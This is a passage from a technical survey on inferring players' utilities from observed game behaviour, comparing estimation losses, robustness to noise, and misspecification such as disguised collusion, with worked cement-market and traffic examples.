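Fitting is harder still in games, because the analyst has to solve for an equilibrium at every trial value of θ. If there are several equilibria, the analyst also has to find the one nearest to each record. The analyst can instead treat the true actions as unknowns and impose the equilibrium conditions as constraints. These include complementarity conditions, which create many separate cases. In the cement market, each firm can be at its lower limit, its upper limit or in between each month, so ten years of monthly data for two firms allow 3²⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹¹⁴.

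Researchers nevertheless use this approach for games in which players choose whole trajectories. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) estimates the trajectories and objectives together, while its baseline first estimates the trajectories and then minimizes KKT residuals. According to *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022), imposing equilibrium gives the same answer as minimizing residuals when the data are exact and can also handle noisy or partial data, but the problem is usually non-convex even in simple games. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) cites a 2020 comparison by Menner and Zeilinger, in which residual methods did worse for a single player even with linear dynamics and a quadratic objective.

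### The suboptimality loss for one player

For a single player, the suboptimality loss is the highest utility the player could have obtained minus the utility of the recorded action. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proposed it for data from many contexts as a tractable substitute for the predictability loss. The suboptimality loss is convex in θ when utility is linear in θ. Chan and colleagues note in their survey that problems of this kind are often tractable but lack the statistical properties of distance-based losses.

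If the player knowingly accepts any action whose utility is within δ of the best, the analyst can subtract δ from the loss and count negative results as zero. The estimator then ignores mistakes that the player would tolerate.

As with the VI residual, an infeasible record can have a negative loss, and an estimator may be able to lower the loss without limit by making the fitted utility more extreme. For problems with unknown constraints, *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) deals with this by penalizing infeasibility and suboptimality separately.

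### Distributionally robust estimation

With few observations, an estimator can also fit the peculiarities of the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues address this with distributionally robust optimization. They minimize the highest average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data, rather than the average loss in the data itself. This distance is roughly the average distance one would have to move the observations to turn one distribution into the other. The analyst can also replace the average loss with the average of only the largest losses, such as the largest tenth.

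When the objective is θᵀx, the robust problem is still a linear or conic program. If the recorded actions could move anywhere, the worst case would add ε times the size of θ to the average loss, so robustness works much like a penalty on large parameters. For quadratic objectives, even computing the worst case for a single θ is NP-hard, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues minimize an upper bound on it.

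If ε is large enough for the true distribution to be within that distance with probability 1 − β, the minimized worst case is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data with at least that probability. Unlike the 2015 guarantees for the VI estimator, this one can apply to noise-free decisions even if the training data are noisy, provided the analyst knows a bound on the noise. But the ε it requires can be very large. With ten context variables and ten decision variables, the part of ε that depends on the sample size eventually falls as N^(−1/20), so halving it takes about a million times as much data. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues chose ε by cross-validation in their experiments.

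One experiment simulated a consumer with a quadratic utility who buys ten products. Each estimator learned from 20 observations and then had to predict the consumer's exact optimal purchases at new prices. In the first version, the recorded purchases were feasible but slightly suboptimal. In the second, random errors of up to 0.1 made some of them infeasible.

| Estimator | Squared prediction error, feasible records | Squared prediction error, some infeasible records |
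|---|---|---|
| VI residual | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| Suboptimality loss | 0.47 | Unbounded |
| Robust suboptimality loss | 0.39 | 0.24 |

When the recorded decisions were feasible, most of the improvement came from changing the loss, and robustness added a little more. Robustness was essential when the records were infeasible, because the worst case is taken only over distributions of feasible decisions.

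Robustness made less difference in their tests with linear objectives, where the suboptimality loss and the VI residual are identical. With ten context variables and ten decision variables, it reduced the squared prediction error from 0.61 to 0.56, and with 50 of each it made almost no difference. The VI estimator was usually slightly better than the robust one at predicting the imperfect decisions themselves.

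They also tried the predictability loss on the linear problems with ten decision variables. With more than ten observations, their solver could not find a feasible solution within 2,000 iterations. On the smaller samples that the solver could handle, the robust suboptimality estimator still predicted better. Consistency is a large-sample property, so it may not help an analyst with ten observations.

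### The suboptimality loss for games

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues saw one advantage in the VI residual, which is that it stays tractable when several agents interact. Feik and colleagues have since shown that the suboptimality loss can be tractable in games too. They define it as the sum of what the players could each gain by deviating alone:

ℓ_sub(θ; x̂, s) = Σ_i max over x_i in X_i of [U_i(x_i, x̂₋ᵢ, s; θ) − U_i(x̂, s; θ)]

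The loss is zero exactly when x̂ is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the utilities are linear in θ, so that U_i = θᵀφ_i(x, s) for known functions φ_i. For any fixed deviation x_i, the gain in brackets is then linear in θ. The loss is a sum of maxima of these linear functions, so it is convex in θ and has no spurious local minima, even though the equilibrium may depend on θ in a complicated way.

To lower the loss, an algorithm needs to know how it changes with θ. If x_i* is player i's best response to the recorded actions of the others, a valid subgradient for one observation is

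g = Σ_i [φ_i(x_i*, x̂₋ᵢ, s) − φ_i(x̂, s)]

A subgradient extends the notion of slope to points where a function has a kink. In the capped cement market with s = 10, suppose the recorded profile is (3, 2). At the true parameters, firm 1 is already at its best response, while firm 2's best response is 1.5. Firm 2's profit contains the terms −b·x₂(x₁ + x₂) and −c₂x₂. Moving x₂ from 2 to 1.5 changes the multiplier of b from −10 to −6.75 and the multiplier of c₂ from −2 to −1.5. The subgradient is therefore 3.25 for b, 0 for c₁ and 0.5 for c₂. A step in the opposite direction lowers b and c₂, which brings firm 2's high output closer to a best response.

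Feik and colleagues minimize the loss with mirror descent, as Cui and colleagues do for the incenter, but they begin each step by computing the players' best responses. The next estimate is the θ that minimizes η·gᵀθ + B(θ, θ_t), where g is the average subgradient over the observations, η is the step size, and B measures the distance from the current estimate θ_t.

After T steps with suitable step sizes, the loss at the average of the estimates exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The algorithm never solves for an equilibrium. With 20 firms and 20 observations, each step requires 400 best responses, which an analyst can compute separately.

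### How the three losses are related

Feik and colleagues prove that, for any feasible observation,

(μ − L/2) · predictability loss ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ VI residual

Here μ is the strong monotonicity constant of F. The smoothness constant L bounds how quickly any player's marginal utility can change with that player's own action. Each player's utility must also be concave in their own action.

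The upper bound holds because a concave utility lies below its tangent, as explained earlier for approximate equilibria.

For the lower bound, let each player deviate to their part of the equilibrium x*, while the others stay at x̂. This may not be the best deviation, so the resulting gains add up to at most the suboptimality loss. Smoothness means that a utility can fall below its tangent by at most L/2 times the squared distance moved. Adding up the players' gains therefore gives

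suboptimality loss ≥ F(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) − (L/2)‖x̂ − x*‖²

Strong monotonicity and the VI at x* imply that the first term is at least μ‖x̂ − x*‖², as in the earlier proof that a small residual implies a nearby equilibrium. Substituting this gives the lower bound.

For the cement firms at (3, 2), the VI residual is 2 and the suboptimality loss is 0.25. The equilibrium is (3, 1.5), so the predictability loss is also 0.25. Here μ = 1 and L = 2, so the constant in the lower bound is zero and the bound gives no information. The same is true for any number of firms with constant unit costs that face the same straight-line price. If each firm also has a quadratic cost of (γ/2)x_i², μ = 1 + γ and L = 2 + γ, so the constant is γ/2.

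The constant of zero is too pessimistic. Suppose each player moves only a fraction t of the way from x̂_i to x*_i. The first term in the proof is then multiplied by t and the second by t², and choosing t = μ/L gives

suboptimality loss ≥ (μ²/2L) · predictability loss

This constant is always positive and never smaller than μ − L/2. For the two firms it is 1/4, and no larger constant would work in the market without caps. For example, if the firms produce (4.2, 0.8) instead of (4, 1), the squared distance is 0.08 and the gains add up to 0.02.

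For quadratic games, Feik and colleagues give a sharper constant that accounts for differences between players. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix M, the average of the Jacobian of F and its transpose minus half of each player's own curvature. Suppose only firm 1 has a quadratic cost, equal to 5x₁². Then μ − L/2 is about −4.1, because L reflects the most curved utility, but the smallest eigenvalue of M is 0.81.

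The suboptimality loss and the VI residual are equal if each player's utility is affine in their own action (its graph is a straight line or a plane), because the tangent is then the utility itself. This holds for firms that take the price as given and have constant unit costs, for players who choose probabilities over a finite list of actions, and for drivers in a Wardrop equilibrium, who ignore their own effect on congestion. In the earlier example with 7,000 cars on the slower road, the VI residual of 7,000 minutes is exactly the time the drivers think they could save by switching. Using the suboptimality loss instead would therefore not help on a road network.

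### How much bias remains

In the one-player example, the three losses differ only by a power of θ, apart from a constant. The utility lost at a recorded action is F²/(2θ), and the squared distance to the predicted action is F²/θ². Minimizing the average of F² gives θ = 0.8. With the suboptimality loss, the average is

[(θ − 1)² + 0.25θ²]/(2θ) = 0.625θ − 1 + 1/(2θ)

which is smallest at θ = √0.8, or about 0.894. The predictability loss gives 1. The suboptimality loss roughly halves the bias, but no amount of data removes the rest.

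The cement market without caps shows the same pattern. Demand is 9 or 11, and the records of both outputs contain errors of 0.2.

| Parameter | True value | Average of F² | Suboptimality loss | Predictability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, one player | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
| b, cement market | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |
| c₁, cement market | 1 | 2.50 | 1.78 | 1 |
| c₂, cement market | 4 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 4 |

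The suboptimality loss still overstates firm 1's cost by 78%, which would matter to a competition authority.

Robust estimation does not correct this bias. Allowing for a worst-case shift of up to 0.1 (root mean square) in the single player's recorded actions lowers the estimate of θ from 0.894 to 0.876, further from the true value.

The remaining bias comes from the curvature of the utility. If the utility were linear in the action, errors that average zero would cancel out of the average loss. In the one-player example, the term θx²/2 turns the noise into an extra loss of 0.125θ, which favors a small θ. For linear utilities, *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* proposes adding a curvature term whose size the analyst chooses, such as −λ‖x‖², and then minimizing the suboptimality loss. The noise then adds the same amount to the loss for every θ, so it does not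 favor flat utilities. With the extra term, θ = 0 also no longer explains every observation, because it predicts the smallest feasible action. The drawback is that the analyst fits a slightly different model from the one assumed, and its predictions match the original model's only as λ approaches zero.

Limits on actions cause bias as well. In the example that Aswani and colleagues used to prove the VI estimator inconsistent, the true parameter is 10. If the analyst moves the infeasible record to the limit and minimizes the sum of the losses, the VI residual gives 8, the suboptimality loss gives 9 and the predictability loss gives 10. (The earlier VI estimate of 9.84 came from minimizing the sum of squares.)

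Another advantage of the suboptimality loss over the VI residual is that it doesn't depend on limits that affect neither the recorded actions nor the best responses. In the earlier example with one month at (3, 1.5) and one at (3, 2), reducing firm 2's capacity from 5 to 3 changed the VI estimate of the firm's cost from 4 to 3. The suboptimality loss gives an estimate of 3.5 at both capacities.

However, the suboptimality loss is more sensitive to isolated mistakes than the VI residual. With two months at (3, 1.5) and one at (3, 2), minimizing the sum of VI residuals gives firm 2's true cost of 4, while minimizing the suboptimality loss gives 3.67. Near a best response, the suboptimality loss grows with the square of the error, so its estimate averages the months, whereas the estimate from the VI residual behaves more like a weighted median.

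### A simulated market of 20 firms

Feik and colleagues compared the VI residual and the suboptimality loss in their simulation of 20 firms and seven markets. Price slopes differ between firms, so the game has no potential function. Demand in each market shifts with an observed signal, and the analyst knows every firm's capacity. They generated 50 such games at random, trained each estimator on 20 observations per game, and tested its predictions on 50 new contexts.

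The noisy data came from adding random errors to the equilibrium outputs and moving any infeasible record to the nearest feasible point. With almost no noise, both estimators predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly. The VI estimator's median prediction error rose sharply once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the equilibrium profile. The suboptimality estimator's error grew much more gradually and stayed low over a far wider range of noise.

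The constants in the two prediction bounds fit this pattern. The collapse of the fitted μ described earlier came at about the noise level where the VI predictions failed, while the smallest eigenvalue of the fitted M stayed positive at every noise level tested. The suboptimality loss uses the curvature of the utility, which the VI residual does not, because a best response depends on how marginal profit changes between the recorded output and the alternative.

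The experiment also varied the number of training observations. With exact data, the two estimators had essentially the same prediction error at every sample size. With high noise, more data made the VI estimator's predictions worse and the suboptimality estimator's better. This is strong evidence for preferring the suboptimality loss in markets like this one, where profits are curved and the records are noisy. But the suboptimality estimator may still not converge to the truth, since the one-player example shows that some bias can remain. The experiment left out the predictability loss, so it does not show how much accuracy an analyst loses by choosing the tractable alternative.

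## When the assumed game is wrong

In the last two sections, the analyst mostly assumed the right game and had trouble with noisy data. A model is misspecified if no value of θ describes how the data arose. The profit formula may have the wrong functional form, the firms may know something the analyst doesn't, or they may not be playing a Nash equilibrium. The estimator still returns an answer in these cases, and sometimes the fit is perfect.

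### Prediction and explanation

Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics, one in which researchers model how data arise and one in which they judge a model by its predictions. Bertsimas and colleagues compare their disagreement with structural economists to this distinction, and their own black-box approach belongs to the second culture.

An analyst who takes the black-box view can say how closely the model should predict new observations from the same source. Good predictions don't justify claims about a firm's costs or profit margin, or about how firms would react to a rule that changes the way they compete. A structural model supports all of these conclusions if it is correct, but may support none of them otherwise. Bertsimas and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and accept that structural methods may support stronger claims when their assumptions hold.

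The black-box view is hard to maintain in practice. Bertsimas and colleagues also suggest using fitted utilities to design new games and road networks, which requires the structural assumption that the utilities would stay the same under the new design.

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, distinguish two kinds of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if no parameters can reproduce the distribution of the data. It is econometrically misspecified if it links the data to the wrong value of the quantity the analyst cares about, such as output after a tax. Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, but a model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the quantity of interest. They add that some parameters have no true value outside their model. If the demand curve is not a straight line, there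 is no true slope b to recover, but output after a tax is still well defined.

### A wrong formula

As in the section on noise, the analyst describes a single player with the utility sx − θx²/2, so F = θx − s. If the player's real utility is instead sx − (2/3)x^(3/2), the marginal cost of x is √x rather than θx, and the best action is x = s². Without noise, the analyst observes x = 1 when s = 1 and x = 4 when s = 2.

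The first observation requires θ = 1 and the second requires θ = 0.5, so no value fits both. The sum of the squared residuals is

(θ − 1)² + (4θ − 2)²

which is smallest at θ = 9/17, or 0.529. The suboptimality loss divides each squared residual by 2θ and gives 0.542. The predictability loss divides it by θ² and gives 0.556. If the two contexts are equally common, each estimator converges to its own value as the data grow. Econometricians call such a limit a pseudo-true parameter. It also depends on which contexts the analyst happens to sample:

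| Share of observations with s = 1 | Squared residual | Suboptimality loss | Predictability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here, the mix of contexts affects the estimates much more than the choice of loss does. Two analysts who study the same player with the same method could report values that differ by a factor of two if one collected data in quiet periods and the other in busy ones. None of the estimates extrapolates well. When s = 3, the player chooses 9, but the three estimates in the 50% row predict between 5.4 and 5.7.

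Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a decision maker who cares about the true parameter should act on the pseudo-true one. They study models whose equations are linear in θ and outnumber the unknowns, as in the example, where the equations are 1 − θ = 0 and 2 − 4θ = 0. They assume that the decision maker knows the distribution of the data exactly, so there is no sampling error, and has prior beliefs about how wrong the equations might be. Acting on the pseudo-true value is right if the decision maker initially believes that the misspecification is negligible and, after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong, still believes that it is as small as the data allow. Seemingly small changes to the prior beliefs overturn this result.

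An analyst might instead set a limit on how far the equations can be off and report every θ within that limit. But the reported range shrinks as the model's fit gets worse, and it is empty once the minimum error exceeds the limit. In the example, the sum of squares equals 17(θ − 9/17)² + 4/17, so a limit of 0.25 allows values from 0.50 to 0.56. If the minimum were zero instead of 4/17, the same limit would allow a range about four times as wide.

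Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson propose intervals that widen instead. They are centered on the pseudo-true value, and their width is proportional to the square root of the smallest achievable misfit. On average they cover the true parameter at the intended rate if the errors in the suitably weighted equations are equally likely to point in any direction. This assumption is implausible for many games. If firms collude, for example, every firm's equation is off in the same direction in every month.

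### A test with a wrong formula and hidden shocks

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their estimator in a simulation with a misspecified model of two firms that set prices under a cap of 0.45. Each firm's demand depended on the logarithm of its own price and on a shock. The analyst saw only the average of the two firms' shocks and an unrelated third number, which accounted for a third of the variation in either firm's shock. The fitted marginal revenue functions were sums of exponentials and linear terms with 22 weights per firm, and no choice of weights could reproduce the logarithm exactly.

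They simulated 40 observations, used 20 to choose the size of a penalty on the weights, and fitted the final model to the other 20. The largest residual in the final fit was 1.06. Their theory implied, with 90% confidence, that at most 21% of new observations would have a larger residual. Of 200 new observations, 2.5% did. The errors in predicted prices averaged −0.002 for one firm and 0.02 for the other, with standard deviations just under 0.05, about a tenth of the price cap. The fitted functions had roughly the right shape but did not match the true ones.

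The 2.5% rate is evidence that the model did not overfit, but not that its residuals were small. Even if the analyst had fixed the weights before seeing any data, a new residual would exceed the largest of 20 earlier ones only one time in 21, or 4.8%, however large the residuals were. The 21% bound is puzzling because, for 20 observations, Theorem 6 gives a figure like that only if the model has one or two parameters, and this one had 44 weights. Presumably the calculation counted only the few weights that the penalty did not shrink to roughly zero.

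The price errors are better evidence for the black-box view, because a model with the wrong formula and a poor indicator still predicted prices reasonably well from 20 observations. But the new observations came from the same simulation with the same cap, so the test does not show how well the model would predict prices if the regulator removed the cap.

Hidden shocks can also bias parameter estimates. Suppose the single player maximizes (s + u)x − x²/2, where u is a shock that only the player sees. The best action is s + u, so the data look exactly like the noisy records in the earlier example, and minimizing squared residuals gives the same biased estimate.

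### Collusion that looks like competition

Suppose that both cement firms have a cost of 1, the price is 10 − x₁ − x₂, and the firms secretly run a cartel. They maximize their joint profit by producing 4.5 units in total, or 2.25 each, at a price of 5.5. An analyst who assumes Nash play and knows the price formula sets each firm's marginal profit to zero:

10 − 2(2.25) − 2.25 − c = 0

This gives a cost of 3.25, with a residual of zero. The estimated profit margin is 2.25 per unit, half the true margin of 4.5. An authority looking for market power would conclude that the two firms are fairly inefficient and compete normally.

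More data on outputs may not help. If the demand intercept s varies from month to month, each firm in the cartel produces (s − 1)/4. Nash competitors with cost c, facing a price slope of b, would each produce (s − c)/(3b). The two formulas are identical if c = 1 and b = 4/3. An analyst who assumes Nash competition and estimates both the cost and the slope will therefore recover the correct cost but get the slope wrong, even though the model fits every month perfectly.

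To see the general pattern, let k measure how much of the lost revenue a firm considers when its extra output lowers the price. A firm that takes the price as given ignores the loss, so k = 0. A Nash competitor counts the loss on its own sales, so k = 1. A member of a two-firm cartel counts the loss on both firms' sales, so k = 2. With equal costs and outputs, each firm produces

x = (s − c)/((2 + k)b)

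and the outputs determine only the product (2 + k)b, which is 4 here. Three quite different markets fit:

| Assumed conduct | Price slope b | Cost | Implied price when s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Nash competition | 4/3 | 1 | 4 |
| Taking the price as given | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The implied prices differ, so an analyst with separate evidence about demand can tell these markets apart. The evidence could be a record of prices, or an estimate of how buyers reacted when a fuel shortage raised the firms' costs. Suppose it shows that b = 1. If the firms are Nash competitors, their cost must then be 3.25 when s = 10 and 4.25 when s = 14, so no constant cost fits both months.

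The Nash model can still fit the cartel's data if marginal cost rises with output. Competitors with a marginal cost of 1 + x would produce the same output as the cartel, at the same price, at every level of demand. Economists call the difficulty of telling the two apart the conduct problem. Timothy Bresnahan's solution, from the early 1980s, is to look for changes in the slope of demand as well as its level. Suppose imports make buyers more sensitive to price, so that b falls from 1 to 0.5 while s stays at 10. The cartel would double each firm's output to 4.5 and keep the price at 5.5. The competitors with rising costs would produce 3.6 each, and the price would rise to 6.4.

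How much the mistake matters depends on the decision. In the table, all three markets respond the same way to a tax on cement, so a government planning a tax can use any of them to forecast output. But if a competition authority broke up a suspected cartel, output would rise to 3 units per firm and the price would fall to 4, whereas the Nash model predicts no change because it assumes the firms already compete.

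### Which behavioral mistakes are harmless

Researchers have studied this question formally in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a single agent's reward function from a sequence of its actions. This requires a behavioral model that links rewards to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize which wrong behavioral models still lead to the right preferences.

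Let f be the assumed model and g the true one, so that an agent with reward R behaves according to g(R). The analyst looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The mistake is harmless if R′ always agrees with R in every respect the analyst cares about. Suppose that f can produce any behavior that g can, and that two rewards which produce the same behavior under f always agree in those respects. Their lemma states that the mistake is then harmless exactly when

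g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

for some transformation t that changes rewards only in respects the analyst doesn't care about.

If the equation holds, R′ and t(R) produce the same behavior under f, so they agree in the relevant respects. Since t(R) also agrees with R, the mistake is harmless. Conversely, if the mistake is harmless, we can define t(R) as the analyst's answer R′.

This argument does not require a single agent, so it also applies to games. For the cement firms, f is Nash play, g is collusion, and t multiplies the price slope by 4/3. The mistake harms an analyst who wants to know the margins, but not one who wants to know only the costs.

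For sequential decisions, Skalse and Abate also work out which transformations preserve the ranking of every possible policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions. There are three, which can be combined:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected value
- paying the agent a discounted bonus for reaching a state and charging the full bonus when it leaves

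A Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain, is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while a model in which the agent always acts optimally is robust to none. For instance, assuming the wrong amount of randomness in a Boltzmann model only rescales the inferred rewards.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the size of the error in the inferred rewards and find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the agent's situation.

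A simple investment shows how sensitive an estimate can be to the discount rate. Suppose a firm is willing to pay at most 100 for a kiln that saves it the same amount every year, starting next year. The saving must be about 5.3 a year if the firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's, but only about 1 a year if it values it at 99%.

To learn both the players' preferences and their behavioral model from the same data, the analyst needs some outside knowledge about how the players decide. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough.

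### Players who make random errors

In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who takes one route 73% of the time and another 27% must be indifferent between them. In the quantal response equilibrium introduced earlier, the same driver prefers the first route but sometimes takes the second by mistake, and τ measures how erratic the choices are.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, start from players who misjudge the cost of each action by a random amount and choose the one that looks cheapest. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this behavior is a quantal response equilibrium. They also show that it is an exact Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player's cost includes an extra term

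λ · Σ p_a log p_a

where p_a is the probability of action a, and λ plays the role of τ. The extra term is lowest when all actions are equally likely, so it works like a penalty for being predictable.

The methods of the earlier sections therefore carry over, with λ(1 + log p_a) added to the pseudo-gradient. The resulting pseudo-gradient is linear in both λ and the unknown costs, so the estimation problem stays linear when the analyst uses observed frequencies for the probabilities. Yu and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is unique under a monotonicity condition on the costs. Their aim is to design costs that encourage players to avoid collisions or share resources fairly.

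When the analyst doesn't know τ, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the ratio of the payoffs to τ by least squares for two players with opposed interests, using the fact that

expected payoff of action a − expected payoff of action 1 = τ · log(p_a/p₁)

The assumed length of the payoff parameter vector then separates the payoffs from τ. The answer is unique if and only if these equations determine every payoff parameter relative to τ and the players do not choose all their actions equally often, since uniform play could mean that their choices do not affect their payoffs. If every action has at least some minimum probability, the errors in both the payoffs and τ shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

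Quantal response allows for random mistakes, which exact equilibrium does not, but it is still an assumption about behavior. If players are learning or misunderstand their opponents, an analyst who fits this model will treat their systematic mistakes as random.

### Players who are still adjusting

Firms may need many months to reach an equilibrium after a shock. In the earlier market with s = 10, b = 1 and costs of 1 and 4, if each firm chooses its best response to what the other produced last month and they start at (3, 1), they move to (4, 1.5) and then to (3.75, 1). An analyst who treats each month as a Nash equilibrium would infer costs of 3, 0.5 and 1.5 for firm 1, although its true cost is always 1.

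Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, assume only that each player tries to improve. A player's new action should earn at least as much as the player's previous action would, given what the others did last time. For firm 1, moving from 3 to 4 while firm 2 produced 1 was an improvement only if

4(10 − 5 − c₁) ≥ 3(10 − 4 − c₁)

which means that c₁ is at most 2. The next move, from 4 to 3.75 while firm 2 produced 1.5, implies that c₁ is at least 0.75. The two moves together give a range that contains the true cost.

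If no parameters satisfy every such inequality, the method minimizes the worst violation. This minimization is a linear program when utilities are linear in the parameters. Maddux and colleagues keep all of its solutions instead of picking one. They apply the method to historical advertising spending by Coca-Cola and Pepsi to estimate how advertising affected market shares.

The assumption is realistic because it is weak, but for the same reason an analyst may learn little from the data. A firm that never changes its output satisfies the inequalities whatever its cost is. An analyst who instead assumes full best responses to last month's outputs could recover firm 1's cost exactly from a single move.

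Adjustment can also be random. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) studies two players with two actions each, such as drivers who can go or yield at a crossing. In one of its models, each player responds to the other's last action, usually but not always with the better reply. The process settles into a unique long-run distribution over the four outcomes, and the estimated utilities are those that make the observed outcomes most likely.

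With two players, however, their actions in the same round are always statistically independent under this long-run distribution. Player 1's current action depends on player 2's last one, which depended on player 1's action before that, so the two players' current actions belong to separate chains. The model therefore cannot explain drivers who nearly always coordinate, with one going and the other yielding. The other model, which assumes a correlated equilibrium, can explain this because it allows a shared signal.

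### Players who misjudge each other

A Nash equilibrium analysis usually assumes that the players know one another's utilities, even though the analyst does not know them. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, drop that assumption. In their example, two cars are in neighboring lanes and one driver wants to change lanes. Each driver is wrong about where the other wants to go, so both drive overcautiously and neither gets ahead. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals could conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

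Khan and colleagues model players who each estimate the others' objectives, compute the equilibrium that those estimates imply, and play their own part in it. The observer tries to infer both the objectives and the estimates. Khan and colleagues prove that this problem is non-convex even when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. For such games, they give lower and upper bounds on the prediction error of an observer who wrongly assumes shared knowledge. The lower bound depends on how much the players' views of the game differ.

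Such mistakes can be hard to detect, as the cement firms show. Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2's cost is 1, when it is 4. Firm 1 expects the equilibrium (3, 3) and produces 3. Firm 2 knows both costs and wrongly assumes that firm 1 does too, so it expects (4, 1) and produces 1. The analyst sees (3, 1), the same outputs as in the first month of the adjustment example. An analyst who assumes that both firms know both costs would infer costs of 3 and 5.

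Changes in demand would not expose the error. If c₁ is firm 1's cost and e is what it believes firm 2's cost to be, it produces

x₁ = (s − 2c₁ + e)/3

at every level of demand, so outputs reveal only 2c₁ − e. The true values c₁ = 1 and e = 1 fit as well as c₁ = 3 and e = 5. If the firms saw each other's outputs they would probably revise their views, so the first months after a firm enters a market may be the most misleading ones to study.

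### Checking the model

Cross-validation on randomly chosen observations checks a model only under conditions like those used to fit it. An analyst who suspects misspecification should hold back whole contexts, for example by fitting the model to months of low demand and testing it on months of high demand. In the cartel example with b known to be 1, the Nash model with the cost inferred at s = 10 predicts that each firm will produce 3.58 at s = 14, but the cartel produces 3.25 per firm. If the slope is also estimated, the Nash model can match the cartel's output at every level of demand, so it passes this test.

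The size of the residuals is informative if the analyst can compare it with something, such as the firms' revenue or the known error rate of the records. Bertsimas and colleagues note that the average residual will be small only if a VI is a good model of the system. The pattern of the marginal utilities may be more informative than their size. In the example where x = s², the fit with θ = 0.529 gives F = −0.47 when s = 1, 0.12 when s = 2 and 1.76 when s = 3. Random errors would not rise steadily with s, so the analyst should suspect the formula.

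A third kind of check asks whether any reasonable costs and demand could explain the data. Economists call this a revealed-preference test. For firms that compete by choosing quantities, known as Cournot competition, it relies on the fact that in equilibrium

(price − marginal cost of firm i)/(output of firm i)

is the same for every firm, because it equals the slope of demand. Suppose that in one month the price is 10 and the firms produce 1 and 4 units. Firm 2's margin cannot exceed 10, so the ratio is at most 2.5 and firm 1's marginal cost is at least 7.5. In another month, the price is 6 and firm 1 produces 2 units. If its marginal cost does not fall as output rises, and its cost function has not changed, it is now selling at a loss on its last unit. No Cournot competitor would do that, whatever the shape of demand.

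This test needs no formula for demand, so a wrong formula cannot cause a false rejection. But it can miss collusion, as it does with the cartel of two identical firms, which passes because equal outputs and equal costs always give equal ratios.

Comparing losses takes little work, since the analyst can refit the same model to the same data. With exact data and a correct model that the data can identify, the VI residual, the suboptimality loss and the predictability loss all give the same estimate. Differences between the estimates indicate noise or misspecification. To separate the two, the analyst can average repeated observations of the same context, which reduces noise but does not correct a wrong formula. Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that the model is right. In the example where x = s², changing the loss changed the estimate by only 5%, while changing the contexts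 changed it by a factor of two.

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio recommend a related check for the generalized method of moments, which fits parameters by matching averages in the data to those the model implies. If there are more averages than parameters, the analyst must choose how to weight them. The J-statistic measures how far the best fit is from matching all the averages. They prove that when misspecification is about as large as sampling error, the range of estimates available at a given standard error is proportional to √J in large samples. A researcher who chose the weights dishonestly could reject any hypothesis with a t-statistic of at least √J, so a J-statistic of 9 would allow a t-statistic of at least 3, which most journals would treat as strong evidence. They examined 36 papers that used these methods in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024. In 22 of them, the model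 had more conditions to match than parameters, but only three papers reported a J-statistic or the corresponding test.

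## Results on road traffic, electricity markets and office energy use

In a simulation, researchers choose the true utilities and can compare their estimates with them. The true utilities of real drivers and companies are unknown, so in field studies researchers can usually check only how well the fitted game predicts behavior. Field data can also be incomplete. For example, a road sensor may record how fast cars move but not how many pass, and researchers must then estimate the missing counts with another model.

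### Traffic in eastern Massachusetts

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their kernel estimator on simulated traffic in Sioux Falls. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues applied it to the roads around Boston in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016). A regional planning agency gave them road capacities and the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. The players are drivers who want to minimize their travel time, and traffic is in a Wardrop equilibrium. As in Sioux Falls, the travel time on each link is its free-flow time multiplied by g(traffic/capacity), where the unknown curve g is the same for all links. They estimated g as a polynomial on 24 links of interstate highway, then used it on larger networks of up to 258 links.

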